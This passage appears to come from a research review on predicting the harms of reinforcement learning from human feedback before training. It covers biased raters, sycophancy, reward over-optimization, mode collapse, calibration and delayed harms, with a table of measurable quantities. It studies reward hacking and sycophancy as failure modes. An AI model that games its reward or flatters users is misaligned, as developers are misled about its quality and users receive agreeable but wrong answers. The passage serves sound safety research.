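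Robotics offers some evidence that such checks work. *CriticHack* (2026) describes one that takes the average learned reward for initial failures in which the robot handled the wrong object, and compares it with the averages for successes and for all attempts. The check needed 120 to 512 labeled attempts, while a single training run used 5,040. In the studies it flagged, training on the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than training on the true reward, and in the others it didn't. Seven of the nine predictions were made before training. But handling the wrong object is much easier to recognize than subtly bad advice, so checks for a chatbot would take more work.

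*PoEM* (2026) proposes another option, which is to preview a reward by combining policies already trained on other rewards. The paper doesn't test whether the preview catches rare failures that are missing from the calibration samples.

### Predictions for each kind of harm

| Source or kind of harm | Deciding quantity | Can developers measure it beforehand? | Has anyone tested a prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
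| Biased raters | Covariance of learned reward and true value | Only with checkers who have the evidence raters lacked | Partly: forecasts of the reward gap held for about 30 steps, with reward models as the standard |
| Sycophancy | Average reward of agreeing minus correcting responses, or the two teachers' rates of giving in | Yes, on questions with known answers | Yes: Shapira and colleagues predicted the direction under best-of-N on another model |
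| Disagreement | How much each group gains or loses | Not from one comparison per person | Only in simulations |
| Over-optimization | True value of the highest-scoring responses, given the number of comparisons and the KL divergence | Partly: true value needs checking | Yes for best-of-N: a curve fitted up to N = 1,000 held to 60,000, with a reward model as the standard |
| Faults of method | Similarity of paired responses for displacement, or boost over lead for collapse | Similarity yes, boost only once training has begun | Yes for similarity: it predicted which groups of pairs would lose probability |
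| Calibration | How much reward favors the model's existing answer, against the gain in accuracy | Yes, on questions with known answers | No: studies compare models before and after |
| Variety | How reward varies with base probability and among equally good responses | Yes, from samples and scores | No advance forecast for a real training run |

The covariance rule gives the quantity that determines whether feedback hurts for biased raters and for the weak-pressure form of sycophancy, and versions of it apply to variety and calibration. It can also describe over-optimization, but only with new measurements as optimization proceeds. For disagreement, it also needs each group's utilities. It doesn't cover faults of method, because in those cases the trained model isn't the ideal solution for the reward the developer had in mind.

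Rajendran instead traces reward hacking, mode collapse and the alignment tax to a single cause, tuning outputs one at a time. Part of the theory can be measured in advance. If outputs are grouped by an easily obtained label, such as the subject of a picture, the variance of any property is the average variance within groups plus the variance between group averages. Rajendran argues that ordinary controls affect only the variance within groups. The experiments used images and crystal structures, not human feedback. The theory also defines the alignment tax as a loss of range, so it doesn't explain why InstructGPT got worse at translation, where each output is right or wrong by itself.

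### Harms that none of these theories predict

The largest gap in the candidate accounts is losses on prompts outside the training set, because none of the accounts predicts which skill will get worse. For now, developers can only test the skills they think matter, and they may miss losses in others.

No one can yet predict what a reward model will learn from labels that haven't been collected. All the tests above started with a finished reward model or a finished set of response pairs. A developer considering whether to buy another 100,000 comparisons must decide earlier, when the only evidence available is how raters behaved on previous data.

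Any check before training would also miss the delayed harms that Anderson and colleagues describe, because even a careful checker could wrongly give a response a high score before its harm appears.
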